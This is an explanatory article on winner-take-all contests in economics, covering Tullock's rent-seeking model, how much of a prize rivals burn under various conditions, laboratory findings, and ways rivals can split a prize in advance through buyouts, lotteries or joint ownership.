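# Winner-take-all contests, rent dissipation and agreements to split the prize in advance

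## How a winner-take-all contest works

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chances of winning a prize. Contest theorists call this spending *effort*, whether it consists of money, research, weapons or legal fees. In a winner-take-all contest, one rival gets the whole prize and the others get nothing for what they spent. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, gives as examples election campaigns, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, patents and bids to host the Olympic Games. The rivals' efforts largely cancel out, so together they end up with less than the prize is worth, and all of them could gain by agreeing in advance who gets what. Contest theory deals with how large this loss is and when such an agreement can hold. Researchers have also applied it to races to build advanced artificial intelligence.

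Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth $100 million. The firm that finishes first owns the invention, and the other has nothing to sell. Each firm sets its research budget without knowing the other's, and a bigger budget raises its chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If each spends $25 million, the winner gains $75 million and the loser loses $25 million, so together they gain $50 million from the patent. The firms spent the other $50 million of its value on two research programmes, although one would have produced the invention.

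### Where the idea came from

Economists used to leave this kind of spending out when they estimated the cost of monopoly. When a monopoly raises its price, some customers stop buying, and economists counted this loss because nobody gains from it. The remaining customers pay more, but economists treated the extra money as a transfer to the firm, not a cost to society. By this measure, monopoly did little harm. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock 2008, a reprint of a 1967 paper) starts from the puzzle that study after study had found very small costs for practices that economists deplore. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) looks back on the episode and reproduces two of the estimates, which put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product.

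Gordon Tullock argued that firms pay to become monopolists. In his example, a firm can invest 99 dollars to drive out its competitors and then earn a monopoly profit of 100. It makes the investment, and its accounts show a profit of only one dollar because the other 99 went into winning the position. Domestic producers likewise spend resources lobbying for tariffs. Theft itself only transfers money, but would-be thieves spend time and tools on stealing it, and householders spend money on keeping them out. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that the loss comes before the theft, while several thieves are still competing to be the one who succeeds.

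Three journals rejected Tullock's paper, two as wrong and one because its editor thought the ideas already well known, before a new and obscure journal printed it. Seven years later the economist Anne Krueger arrived at essentially the same theory without citing Tullock and gave it its lasting name, rent seeking. A rent here is a gain that comes from a privilege and that an open market would not provide. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger looked at import licences in countries that restricted imports. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building capacity it had no use for. Where they divided the licences among all applicants, too many small wholesalers set up in business to apply. Where they decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Krueger put the value of such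 rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and the value of import licences alone at about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968.

Those percentages measure the prizes, not what firms spent pursuing them, which Krueger thought difficult or impossible to observe directly. Early writers on the subject instead assumed, as Hillman and Long point out, that the competition used up the whole rent. Whether rivals would spend that much depends on their incentives, and in 1980 Tullock proposed a small game in which one can work out the answer.

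### The two-player contest

The prize in Tullock's game has a value that both players know; here it is the patent worth 100. Effort is what each firm spends, x for firm 1 and y for firm 2. A contest success function turns the two efforts into each firm's chance of winning. In the simplest version a firm's chance equals its share of total effort:

chance of firm 1 = x / (x + y)

If firm 1 spends 30 and firm 2 spends 10, firm 1 has a three-in-four chance of winning. Tullock later described the arrangement as a lottery in which players buy as many tickets as they like, one winning ticket is drawn from a hat, and losing tickets are not refunded. *The Rent-Seeking Society* (Tullock 2005), a collection of his papers, includes this lottery among its variations on the game.

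A firm's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, minus its effort:

payoff of firm 1 = 100 × x / (x + y) − x

Tullock's full version raises each effort to a power r, which makes the chance of winning x^r / (x^r + y^r). The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 0, effort makes no difference and each contestant has an even chance. The higher r is, the more a small lead in effort adds to the chance of winning. The derivation below uses r = 1, the case economists have studied most.

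One justification for making chances follow this ratio is based on luck. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), a survey of economic models of fighting, describes a result by Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley. If each side's performance equals its effort multiplied by a random factor with an exponential distribution, and the better performance wins, each side's chance of winning is exactly its share of total effort. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connects the ratio rule to models of patent races. Another justification lists properties that any reasonable rule should have and shows that only the ratio form, with effort raised to some power, has them all. Corchón accepts most of the list but doubts the requirement that a rival's withdrawal leave the relative chances of the others unchanged. In his counterexample,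 two teams are equally likely to win a three-team league, but one is certain to win if the third team drops out, because it always beats the other head to head. This problem can't occur with only two rivals.

### Why each firm spends 25

Consider firm 1's decision when it expects firm 2 to spend y. One more unit of effort costs 1. It also raises firm 1's chance of winning, at the rate y / (x + y)², and each point of that chance is worth a hundredth of the prize. Firm 1 therefore goes on spending as long as 100 × y / (x + y)² is greater than 1. The gain from each further unit shrinks as x grows, so there is a single best stopping point, where the gain and the cost are equal:

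100 × y / (x + y)² = 1

Firm 2 reasons in the same way and stops where 100 × x / (x + y)² = 1. The two conditions have the same denominator, so both hold only if x equals y. Putting x in place of y in the first condition gives 100x / 4x² = 1, or 25 / x = 1, so each firm spends 25. Each wins half the time, so it expects 50 from the patent and a payoff of 25 after costs.

This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Corchón proves that a contest between equal rivals has only one such equilibrium for a broad family of success functions, including this one. The figures below show what firm 1 gets from various budgets when firm 2 spends 25.

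| Firm 1 spends | Its chance of winning | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 18.6 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 30 | 54.5% | 24.5 |
| 40 | 61.5% | 21.5 |

A firm that cuts its budget alone loses more in expected winnings than it saves. If both firms cut to 10, each would still win half the time and would expect a payoff of 40 instead of 25, but neither would stay there. Against a rival spending 10, a firm does best by spending about 21.6, which gives it an expected payoff of 46.8 and leaves the rival with 21.6, less than the rival would get in an all-out race. The rival's best reply is to raise its spending to nearly 25, which brings both firms close to their original budgets. Mutual restraint is even less stable at lower levels. If both firms spend nothing and a coin toss would settle the contest, either one can win for certain by spending a cent.

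This happens because the two firms' chances of winning always add up to one, so any spending that raises one firm's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. Each firm counts its own gain and has no reason to count its rival's loss. Their joint payoff is always 100 minus their total spending, so the spending leaves them worse off together.

Tullock thought he saw the pattern in advertising. He believed producers were delighted when television advertising was restricted, first for alcohol and then for cigarettes. The restrictions reduced every producer's advertising at once, and none of them would have cut back alone. His evidence was only an impression, but the model predicts this reaction when rivals' efforts cancel out.

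Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, discuss a laboratory experiment in which Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of subjects compete for an 8-dollar prize under the simple ratio rule. In equilibrium, each subject would spend a quarter of the prize, or 2 dollars. The subjects spent 2.24 dollars on average, so the pairs used up 56 percent of the prize instead of the predicted 50 percent. The excess is small but probably not due to chance.

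Rent dissipation is total effort divided by the value of the prize. In the two-player contest, each rival's effort equals a quarter of the prize's value, so rent dissipation is one half whatever the prize is worth. A patent worth ten times as much therefore draws ten times the effort. The fraction rises with the number of rivals and with decisiveness.

Society does not necessarily lose the same 50 as the two firms. Tullock refused to call research races rent seeking, though he saw the resemblance. He imagined three companies competing for a patent worth $1 million. One spends $1 million and wins it, while the other two spend $800,000 each and get nothing, so together they spend $2.6 million on a $1 million prize. Much of the losers' work would repeat the winner's. But such competition also produces inventions, and Tullock doubted that anyone knew how to design a better arrangement. He reserved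 the term "rent seeking" for cases such as lobbying for a privilege, where the prize itself makes society poorer. In the two-firm example, society loses less than 50 to the extent that the losing laboratory learned something useful or the race brought the invention forward.

### A chance of the whole or a share for certain

Corchón notes that x / (x + y) can also stand for the fraction of the prize that a rival receives, instead of its chance of receiving all of it. Two lobbies fighting over a subsidy, for example, may each get part of what they want, with the final rate nearer to the position of the side that spent more. Each lobby's payoff is then its share of the 100 prize, minus its effort. This is the same formula as before, so each side still spends 25, and their combined effort equals half the prize.

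Dividing a prize does not by itself reduce wasted effort. If the shares depend on effort, rivals compete as hard for them as they would for the whole prize. Division stops the waste only if the rivals fix the shares in some other way and then do not compete to change them.

The equivalence holds for risk-neutral players, who care only about the average result. Under the share reading, each rival finishes 25 ahead for certain, while in the winner-take-all race one finishes 75 ahead and the other 25 behind. Hillman and Long point out that a risk-averse player, who would accept a somewhat lower average in exchange for certainty, does not regard these as equally good. Suppose a firm's owner has savings of 100 and values wealth by its square root, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion. An even chance of ending with 175 or 75 is worth as much to the owner as a certain 119.8, so he values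 the race at about 20 and the certain share at 25. Risk aversion can also change how much each player spends, and by different amounts in the two kinds of contest, so conclusions about one do not automatically apply to the other.

### What competing is worth

A rival's contest payoff is what it expects from competing, after subtracting its own effort. For each firm in the race, that is 25. The contest payoff is also the least a rival will accept in any agreement made in place of the contest, so each firm will turn down an offer of 20 and has reason to take an offer of 30.

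The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every rival prefers to competing. For the two firms, it is every split of the patent's value that gives each more than 25. An even split and a 70–30 split are both in the range, but an 80–20 split is not, because the firm with 20 would rather race. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly describe settlements between armed parties as bargains shaped by the fight that would otherwise follow. In their account, arming improves a party's bargaining position, so a rival may spend on arms even when it expects never to use them.

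The two firms could reach a point inside the range in several ways. They could own the patent jointly and run one laboratory, or one could pay the other to stay out. They could also toss a coin for the right to do the research, and each would expect 50 before subtracting the cost of doing the research once. Any of these leaves both better off than the race, and both can work that out before spending anything. The puzzle is why rivals do not agree first if competing uses up half the prize.

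## How much of the prize is burned

Two equal rivals under the simple ratio rule burn half the prize, but in other contests the share burned can range from almost none to all. It depends on how many rivals compete, how evenly matched they are, how strongly their spending affects who wins and whether they can see one another spending. Rivals who would burn more of the prize could gain more from agreeing in advance to split it.

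### More rivals and higher decisiveness

Suppose n firms are racing for the patent. Firm 1 spends x and each of the other n − 1 firms spends y. With decisiveness r, firm 1's chance of winning is

x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r)

As in the two-firm race, firm 1 goes on spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For a prize worth V, that happens when

V × r(n − 1)x^(r−1)y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r)² = 1

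Equal firms face the same condition, so they spend the same amount. Putting x in place of y makes the numerator r(n − 1)x^(2r−1) and the denominator n²x^(2r). The powers of x then cancel except for a single x in the denominator, which gives

effort of each firm = V × r(n − 1) / n²

total effort = V × r(n − 1) / n

Rent dissipation is therefore r(n − 1)/n, which is one half for two firms at r = 1, as before.

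| Rivals | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% on average |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% on average |

Each firm's contest payoff is V/n minus its effort, and it shrinks quickly as rivals join. At r = 1 and a prize of 100, the payoff is 25 with two firms, 11.1 with three and 1 with ten. At r = 0.5, equal rivals together never burn more than half the prize, however many compete.

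The formula holds only when r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, firms would lose money by following it. With ten firms and r = 2, each would spend 18 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, and it could avoid the expected loss of 8 by spending nothing. Lower budgets are not stable either. If every firm spent 10, all would break even on average, but a firm that doubled its budget to 20 would have a 31 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 10.8.

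Equal firms cannot all settle on the same budget, so each picks its budget at random, with probabilities that its rivals cannot exploit. This is called a mixed strategy. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) brings together earlier results for every value of r. Once r reaches n/(n − 1), equal rivals who all use the same strategy gain nothing on average from the contest, so their average total effort equals the prize. For two rivals, this happens once r reaches 2. The table therefore shows 100 percent for three and ten rivals at r = 2, where the formula would have given 133 and 180 percent.

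### When the highest effort wins

As r rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and everyone pays. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) solves this case for equal rivals, with lobbying in mind. It first shows why rivals cannot settle on fixed budgets. A rival who spends something, but less than the highest spender, is sure to lose and would do better to spend nothing. A sole highest spender could spend slightly less and still win. If several tie at the top, any one could win outright by adding a little.

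In equilibrium, two rivals competing for a prize of 100 each pick a budget between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A rival who spends 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, for expected winnings of 30, and one who spends 80 has expected winnings of 80. Every budget breaks even on average, so neither rival has a reason to prefer one over another. Each spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

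With n rivals, the chance that a given rival spends no more than x is (x/100)^(1/(n−1)). The chance of outspending all the others is then still x percent, so every budget still breaks even on average. Rivals choose small budgets more often than when there are only two of them. With ten, each spends less than 1 about 60 percent of the time and 10 on average, so total spending still averages 100. In some equilibria, some rivals stay out altogether, but at least two always compete, and together those who compete spend the whole prize on average. Economists who assumed full dissipation had usually justified it by free entry, but Hillman and Samet's result holds with only two lobbies.

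A minimum stake reduces the waste a little. If two rivals must each stake at least 20 to compete, each stays out a fifth of the time. Both stay out one time in 25, so nobody gets the prize, and average total effort falls to 96.

Unequal rivals burn much less. Suppose the patent is worth 100 to the first firm and 50 to the second. The second firm will never spend more than 50, so the first can guarantee itself a payoff of about 50 by spending slightly more than that. For the first firm to be willing to pick at random, every budget x between 0 and 50 must give it that same payoff:

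100 × (chance that the second firm spends less than x) − x = 50

The chance in brackets must therefore be 0.5 + x/100, so the second firm spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks a budget at random, with equal chances, between 0 and 50. The second firm's expected payoff is zero, and it breaks even at every budget in that range only if the first firm always picks at random in the same way between 0 and 50. The first firm then spends 25 on average and the second 12.5, so expected total effort is 37.5.

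If the patent were worth 50 to both firms, they would spend 50 in total. Doubling its value to one of them therefore lowers total effort, because the other firm gives up half the time. Value is also lost because the second firm wins one time in four, and the patent then goes to a firm that values it at 50 instead of 100. This is an average loss of another 12.5. After both losses, the two firms' payoffs add up to 50, half of what the patent is worth to the first firm.

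### Can rivals spend more than the prize?

Tullock thought that rivals might together spend more than the prize is worth. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue against this when players choose fixed budgets. Any player can spend nothing and lose nothing, so no player's equilibrium payoff is below zero. The payoffs add up to the prize minus total spending, so total spending cannot exceed the prize. Baye and colleagues proved that in Tullock's game expected total spending cannot exceed the prize when players randomise either.

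The limit on total spending applies only to the average, because two rivals who pick their budgets at random may both pick high ones. If one spends 70 and the other 60, they have spent 130 in total on a prize worth 100. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999) calculated in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* that, in an all-pay auction between equal rivals, total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two players, and that the frequency falls towards 44 percent as the number of players grows. A single case in which lobbies spent more than a privilege was worth therefore doesn't prove that they miscalculated, though it would if they always spent more.

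### What lowers the waste

Inequality also reduces waste under the simple ratio rule. Cornes and Hartley let a unit of one rival's effort count for more than a unit of the other's. If the two rivals' efforts have weights a and b, rent dissipation is

2ab / (a + b)²

Two equally productive firms together burn half the prize. If one firm's research is three times as productive as the other's, each spends 18.75 on a prize of 100, so they burn 37.5 percent of it. At nine to one, they burn 18 percent. The weaker firm is unlikely to win and spends less, so the stronger firm can spend less too. Unequal productivity reduces the waste only when there are few rivals. Cornes and Hartley show that when there are many firms of each type and a constant return to effort, only the most productive type spends anything. Its members compete as equals and burn nearly the whole prize.

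Having few rivals lowers the waste too, but something must be keeping the others out. If it is an entry cost, such as building a laboratory, the firms that enter spend that money on winning the prize too. Suppose each firm must pay 1 to enter the race for the 100 patent, with r = 1. Firms enter as long as their contest payoff covers the fee, so ten enter, each with a payoff of exactly 1 before the fee. They spend 90 on the race and 10 on entry. With a fee of 25, two firms enter and spend 50 on the race and 50 on entry. A fee of 20 also lets in two firms and leaves them with 10 between them. Cornes and Hartley prove that when entry costs are small, entry and effort together consume almost the whole prize. This happens even when decisiveness is low. At r = 0.5, many firms burn only half the prize in the race itself, but the remaining profits attract more entrants until entry costs use up the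 rest. Small contests therefore save resources only where something other than cost limits entry, such as a law or a connection that outsiders cannot buy.

Risk-averse contestants bid less in Hillman and Samet's all-pay auction because only one of them can win the prize.

The order of moves also matters when more than two firms compete. With two, if firm 1 spends x in public before firm 2 chooses, firm 2's best reply under the simple ratio rule brings their total to 10√x. Firm 1's payoff is then 10√x − x, which is highest at x = 25, the same as in the simultaneous race. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) solves the case of any number of equal players who each move once, some of them after seeing what earlier players have spent. Three players moving in turn burn 78.9 percent of the prize, compared with 66.7 percent if they move simultaneously. Five moving in turn burn more than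 24 moving simultaneously.

An early mover who knows that others are watching spends extra to discourage them. Later movers cut back, but by less than the early mover adds. For a prize of 100, Hinnosaar's equations imply efforts of 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 by the first, second and third player, and payoffs of 9.6, 7.0 and 4.5. Each would get 11.1 if all three chose at the same time, so even the first mover is worse off when efforts are visible. Hinnosaar concludes that a government wanting to reduce wasteful lobbying should keep lobbies' spending hidden from one another until all have chosen, and that one wanting more research should publish each team's progress.

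### Contests fought in rounds

Many contests consist of a series of battles, such as court rulings, primary elections or competing technical standards. Contestants put effort into each battle, and whoever wins enough of them takes the prize. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, asked whether a long enough series would lead contestants to spend as much on effort as the prize is worth.

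In a best-of-three race for the 100 patent, with the simple ratio rule in each round, the firms' incentives change as the race proceeds. If they reach a third round, each spends 25 and has an expected payoff of 25, as in a single-round race. The leader after one round therefore gets 100 if it wins the second and expects 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The trailing firm has only 25 at stake, because it expects 25 if it wins the second round and gets nothing if it loses. The leader spends 14.1 in the second round and the trailing firm spends 4.7, so the leader wins that round three times out of four. In the first round each firm spends 16.4. Total effort over the whole race averages 64.1, more than the 50 spent in a single-round race but far less than the prize.

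An early win, even a lucky one, makes the trailing firm less willing to spend, so the leader can spend less as well. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Deng, Fu and colleagues prove that it never disappears in a best-of series, however long. They find the same for a tug-of-war, where the prize goes to the first firm to lead by a set number of wins. Although a tug-of-war could go on forever, total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however large the required lead. The effect persists because only the tally of wins counts in both formats, so an early win keeps its value throughout the contest.

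The result reverses when a lead is easy to lose. If a player must win a set number of rounds in a row, one defeat wipes out its lead, so the trailing player always has reason to keep spending. As the required streak gets longer, total effort approaches the full value of the prize. The paper proves that a contest burns almost the whole prize if and only if each player is very likely to be far behind at some point before the end. It applies the idea to emerging technologies, where a change in the environment can undo an incumbent's advantage. The proofs assume diminishing returns to effort within each round, which in Tullock's formula means r of at most 1.

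### Why lobbying looks cheap

Cornes and Hartley report that Tullock objected to the claim that rivals burn the whole prize. He thought it could "explain too much", since he knew of cases in which spending fell well short of the rent. Economists call this gap between large prizes and small outlays the Tullock paradox. Alex Dickson and co-authors list explanations that others have offered, including risk aversion, differences in how much rivals value the prize and uncertainty about how many rivals there are. Deng, Gafni and colleagues cite work by Roger Myerson and Karl Wärneryd, which found that uncertainty about the number of rivals lowers total effort in most cases. Another explanation is that groups do much of the lobbying. A tariff helps every firm in an industry, including those that paid nothing towards winning it, so each firm prefers to let the others pay.

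A large gap would make these explanations less plausible. Suppose two lobbies together spent one dollar for every hundred at stake. Under the ratio rule with equal rivals, r would have to be 0.02, meaning that effort hardly affects the outcome. If inequality alone were responsible, one lobby's dollar would have to count about 200 times as much as the other's. In an all-pay auction, the weaker lobby would have to value the prize at about a fiftieth of what the stronger one does. Such extreme inequality is possible when an industry faces scattered opponents, but hard to believe when two large companies compete for the same contract. Several causes could also work together. Some effort may not look like lobbying, such as the unneeded factory capacity that Krueger's firms built to qualify for import licences, in which case recorded outlays understate the waste.

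### What people spend in the laboratory

Laboratory subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) compiles results from earlier experiments with the simple ratio rule. In an experiment by Potters and colleagues, pairs of subjects played thirty rounds and spent on average 68 percent more than the equilibrium amount. In the last ten rounds they still spent more than 50 percent above it. Lim and colleagues varied the number of rivals competing for a prize of 1,000. Pairs spent 30 percent more than predicted, and groups of four spent 61 percent more. Groups of nine spent more than three times the predicted amount, or nearly three times the value of the prize.

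The excess also depends on how much money subjects have to spend. Roman Sheremeta ran several contests with four players and a prize of 120, in which the equilibrium effort is 22.5 each. Subjects who started each round with 120 spent 52 percent too much, those with 60 spent 33 percent too much, and those with 40 spent 4 percent too little. This pattern fits an explanation from Lim and colleagues, that if people make random mistakes around the best choice, a large budget leaves more room to err upwards than downwards. In their model, people overspend whenever the equilibrium effort is less than half of what they have, which was true of Sheremeta's two richer groups but not of the poorest. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

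Mistakes may not fully explain overspending. Some subjects seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, and Sheremeta found support for this when he tried to measure it. Risk aversion is an unlikely cause because, although in theory it can raise or lower spending, the more risk-averse subjects spent less in experiments. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* considers a different mechanism, in which players succeed by doing better than their rivals, whatever their absolute payoff. In the two-firm race, a firm that raises its budget from 25 to 30 cuts its own payoff to 24.5 but its rival's to 20.5, so it finishes ahead. The paper also cites overspending in all-pay auction experiments, and an eight-part experiment by Sheremeta that found significant support for the existing explanations, which suggests that overspending has more than one cause.

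Subjects do not always overspend. Baye and colleagues report that when Millner and Pratt raised r to 3, their pairs burned 84 percent of the prize, while theory predicts close to 100 percent. All these subjects were people, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published study comparing language models with humans in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

Fallucchi and colleagues also ran their own experiment to see whether subjects learn to spend less. They put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. Each round, every student received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them competing for a prize of 1,000. In half the sessions students competed in a lottery for the whole prize, and in the other half for shares of it. Students in some groups saw only their own earnings after each round, while those in others also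 saw their rivals' spending and earnings. In every case, risk-neutral equilibrium spending is about 222 points per student, or 667 per group. The table shows the results for the last 30 rounds.

| Contest and feedback | Average group effort | Percentage of equilibrium | Rounds in which effort exceeded the prize | Students earning less than by spending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, own results only | 657 | 98% | 6% | 0% |
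| Share, rivals' results too | 794 | 119% | 23% | 12% |
| Lottery, own results only | 1,110 | 166% | 59% | 70% |
| Lottery, rivals' results too | 752 | 113% | 26% | 27% |

The share contest is easier to learn from, because a student who knows her own effort and her share can work out how much the others spent and adjust. Seeing rivals' earnings raised spending in that contest, because as long as the group burns less than the whole prize, the biggest spender earns the most and others copy her. In the lottery, a student who sees only her own results learns whether she won, but she can infer little from that about whether her budget was sensible. Most students in that condition kept losing money for 60 rounds. Lottery students who could see their rivals' choices moved towards the best reply to those choices, and group effort fell.

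This does not contradict Hinnosaar's result that visible effort raises total effort. In his model, players see what others have already spent in the same contest and can still respond. The Nottingham students saw what others had spent only after the round was over, when they could learn from it but it could no longer deter anyone.

The researchers then let students in a new set of lottery groups choose whether to spend publicly or privately. Public and private points cost the same and counted equally towards winning. Students kept the vast majority of their spending private, and in the last 30 rounds their groups spent 1,196 points on average, again more than the prize was worth.

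## Splitting the prize before anyone spends

Two equal firms racing for the patent worth 100 each expect a net gain of 25, and both can do better by agreeing on a split before either spends anything. Assuming for now that the firms keep their agreement, they still have to find a split that both prefer to racing, and a way to carry it out when the prize is a single patent.

### Why the bargaining range is as wide as the effort saved

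Let u1 and u2 be the two firms' contest payoffs, and let s be the part of the prize that firm 1 gets under an agreement. Firm 1 agrees only if s is at least u1. Firm 2 gets 100 − s and agrees only if that is at least u2, so s can't be more than 100 − u2. Acceptable values of s therefore run from u1 to 100 − u2, and

width of the range = 100 − u1 − u2

Since u1 and u2 add up to 100 minus total effort, the width of the range equals total effort. In the patent race, the range runs from 25 to 75, a width of 50, which is the amount the firms would have spent. The argument also holds for unequal firms, although their range is not centred on an even split.

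Decisiveness widens the range because it raises effort:

| Decisiveness (r) | Each firm's effort | Each firm's contest payoff | Shares that both prefer to racing | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |

At r = 2, both firms expect to gain nothing from racing, so even a 99–1 split leaves both better off. With three equal firms at r = 1, each expects 11.1 from the race. They can accept any split that gives each firm at least that much, which leaves 66.7 to divide as they like. A wide range of acceptable splits makes agreement possible, but it also gives the firms more to haggle over.

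Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, applied the same reasoning to states. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states cA and cB, as fractions of what is at stake. Both would then rather accept any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB than fight. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs. If each state has an even chance of winning and a cost of one quarter, the range runs from 25 to 75 percent, as in the patent race.

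Any other cost of competing widens the range too. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, considers two sides that have already armed and shows that the range grows with the losses a defeated side would suffer, relative to the prize. He suggests that the severe destruction a nuclear war would cause has helped to prevent one so far. When rivals have not yet spent anything, such losses also raise the effort they would make. Suppose the loser of the patent race must pay 10 to close its laboratory. Winning is now worth 110 more than losing, so each firm spends 27.5 instead of 25, and its contest payoff falls to 17.5. The range runs from 17.5 to 82.5. Its width of 65 is the 55 in effort plus the 10 closing cost, both of which the firms avoid by agreeing.

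Risk aversion has a similar effect. The risk-averse owner with savings of 100 values the race at about 20. If both firms have owners like him, and each would still spend 25 on the race, each would settle for about 20. The range of splits both would accept is then about 60 wide, 10 more than the effort saved.

Only effort that the agreement saves widens the range. If one laboratory must still spend 15 to make the invention, the firms have 85 to divide instead of 100. The firm that stays out can then expect between 25 and 60, a range of 35.

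### Buying the other side out

A patent is hard to divide, but one firm can pay its rival to stay out and then take the patent alone. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, work out the price under the simple ratio rule. In a contest for a prize worth V, each firm would spend V/4 and win half the time, for an expected payoff of V/4. The rival will therefore not stay out for less than V/4, and the buyer will pay up to 3V/4. At the lowest price the buyer keeps 3V/4, and at any price in this range the two payoffs add up to V, twice their total from the contest.

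For the patent, the price lies between 25 and 75. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's model the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it offers 25 and keeps 75. A seller who could name the price would ask for 75. In the laboratory, the prize was 60 and the theory predicted that subjects would offer 15 and recipients would accept. Subjects instead offered amounts much closer to an even split, and roughly a third of recipients still refused, although refusing meant a costly contest. A buyer who offers the theoretical minimum therefore runs a real risk of having to race.

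The buyer also needs money before it has the prize. Under the simple ratio rule, the lowest price is 25, which the buyer would have spent on the race anyway. In a less decisive contest, the buyer needs more than it would have spent on the race. At r = 0.5, each firm would spend 12.5 and expect a net gain of 37.5, so the buyer needs at least 37.5, three times what it would have spent.

Drug makers have a reason to make such deals. When a drug's patent expires in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration gives the first firm to apply for a generic version 180 days of exclusive rights to sell it. A generic greatly reduces the branded drug's revenue, so the original patent holder can gain by paying that firm to delay. Kimbrough and Sheremeta also cite a survey in which 42 percent of rural Paraguayan households admitted giving gifts to potential thieves to discourage them from stealing.

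### Drawing lots

Rivals who have no money to pay one another can draw lots. In a weighted lottery for a prize of 100, a firm with a chance q of winning expects 100 × q, so both firms prefer the lottery to the race when q is between 25 and 75 percent.

A coin toss leaves the firms as far apart as the race does. The winner has 100 and the loser has nothing, compared with 75 and minus 25 after the race. Each firm has an even chance either way and is 25 better off with the toss, whether it wins or loses. Even a very cautious owner therefore prefers the toss to the race, although he would like a certain 50 better still. Neither firm spends anything on the toss because spending can't improve its odds.

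Rivals can also combine a draw with a payment. A buyer with only 10 in cash could offer all of it plus a 15 percent chance of the patent. This offer would be worth 25 on average to the other firm, the least it will accept, and would leave the buyer with 75 on average.

A draw needs a procedure that neither side can rig and a loser who accepts the result. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A firm that has just lost the toss gets nothing if it accepts the result, but could expect 25 from racing. Powell (2006) therefore classes indivisibility as a commitment problem.

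### Owning the prize together or in turns

Joint ownership suits an indivisible prize whose benefits the rivals can share. The two firms could put the patent into a company they both own, run one laboratory and split the profit in fixed proportions. They would also have to keep acting as a single seller, because if both made the product and competed on price, they would drive down the profit they meant to share. Shared control also works in some disputes between states. Slantchev (2005) lists it alongside side payments in his discussion of indivisible stakes in *The Causes of War*.

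Taking turns suits a prize that yields something every year. The firm that goes first has an advantage, because people value early income more than late income. Suppose a patent lasts twenty years and earns the same amount each year, and the firms value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's. If firm 1 holds the patent for the first ten years and firm 2 for the last ten, firm 1 gets 74 percent of the total value and firm 2 gets 26 percent. Firm 2 would do almost as well by racing. If the firms swap every year instead, the shares are about 53 and 47 percent. Short turns are fairer, but some prizes, such as a factory or control of a government, are hard to hand over every year.

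### When indivisibility still leads to a contest

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as Fearon's example of which prince sits on the throne of Spain. If the throne is worth 100 to each of two claimants and the bargaining range runs from 25 to 75, the only possible divisions, 100–0 and 0–100, both fall outside it. Two rational sides may then fight, although both would have preferred an even split if one were possible.

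Fearon accepted this logic but thought that it rarely explains wars. States usually bargain over several matters at once, so one side can give way on the throne and gain something elsewhere. They can also pay one another, alternate or draw lots. He noted that princes bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Alaska from Russia and Louisiana from France, although military threats in the United States Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the attempt failed and the war came that year. Fearon asked what stops leaders from making such arrangements, and he expected the answer to lie more often in domestic politics than in the thing they were fighting over.

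Skaperdas argues that indivisibility can lead to war only if the sides have neither money nor a substitute for it, if they have too little of it to pay, or if they will not exchange the contested object for money. He thinks the first two conditions may often have held in earlier times, when wealth was hoarded as gold and silver and a threatened ruler might not have had enough to buy off an invader. They matter less where a buyer can borrow against the prize or pay in instalments from what it earns. His example of the third condition is territory claimed by two ethnic groups, but he thinks that for every member of a group who would refuse any price, many others might accept compensation for the loss of ancestral land. Whether the land is for sale then depends on whose preferences decide for the group.

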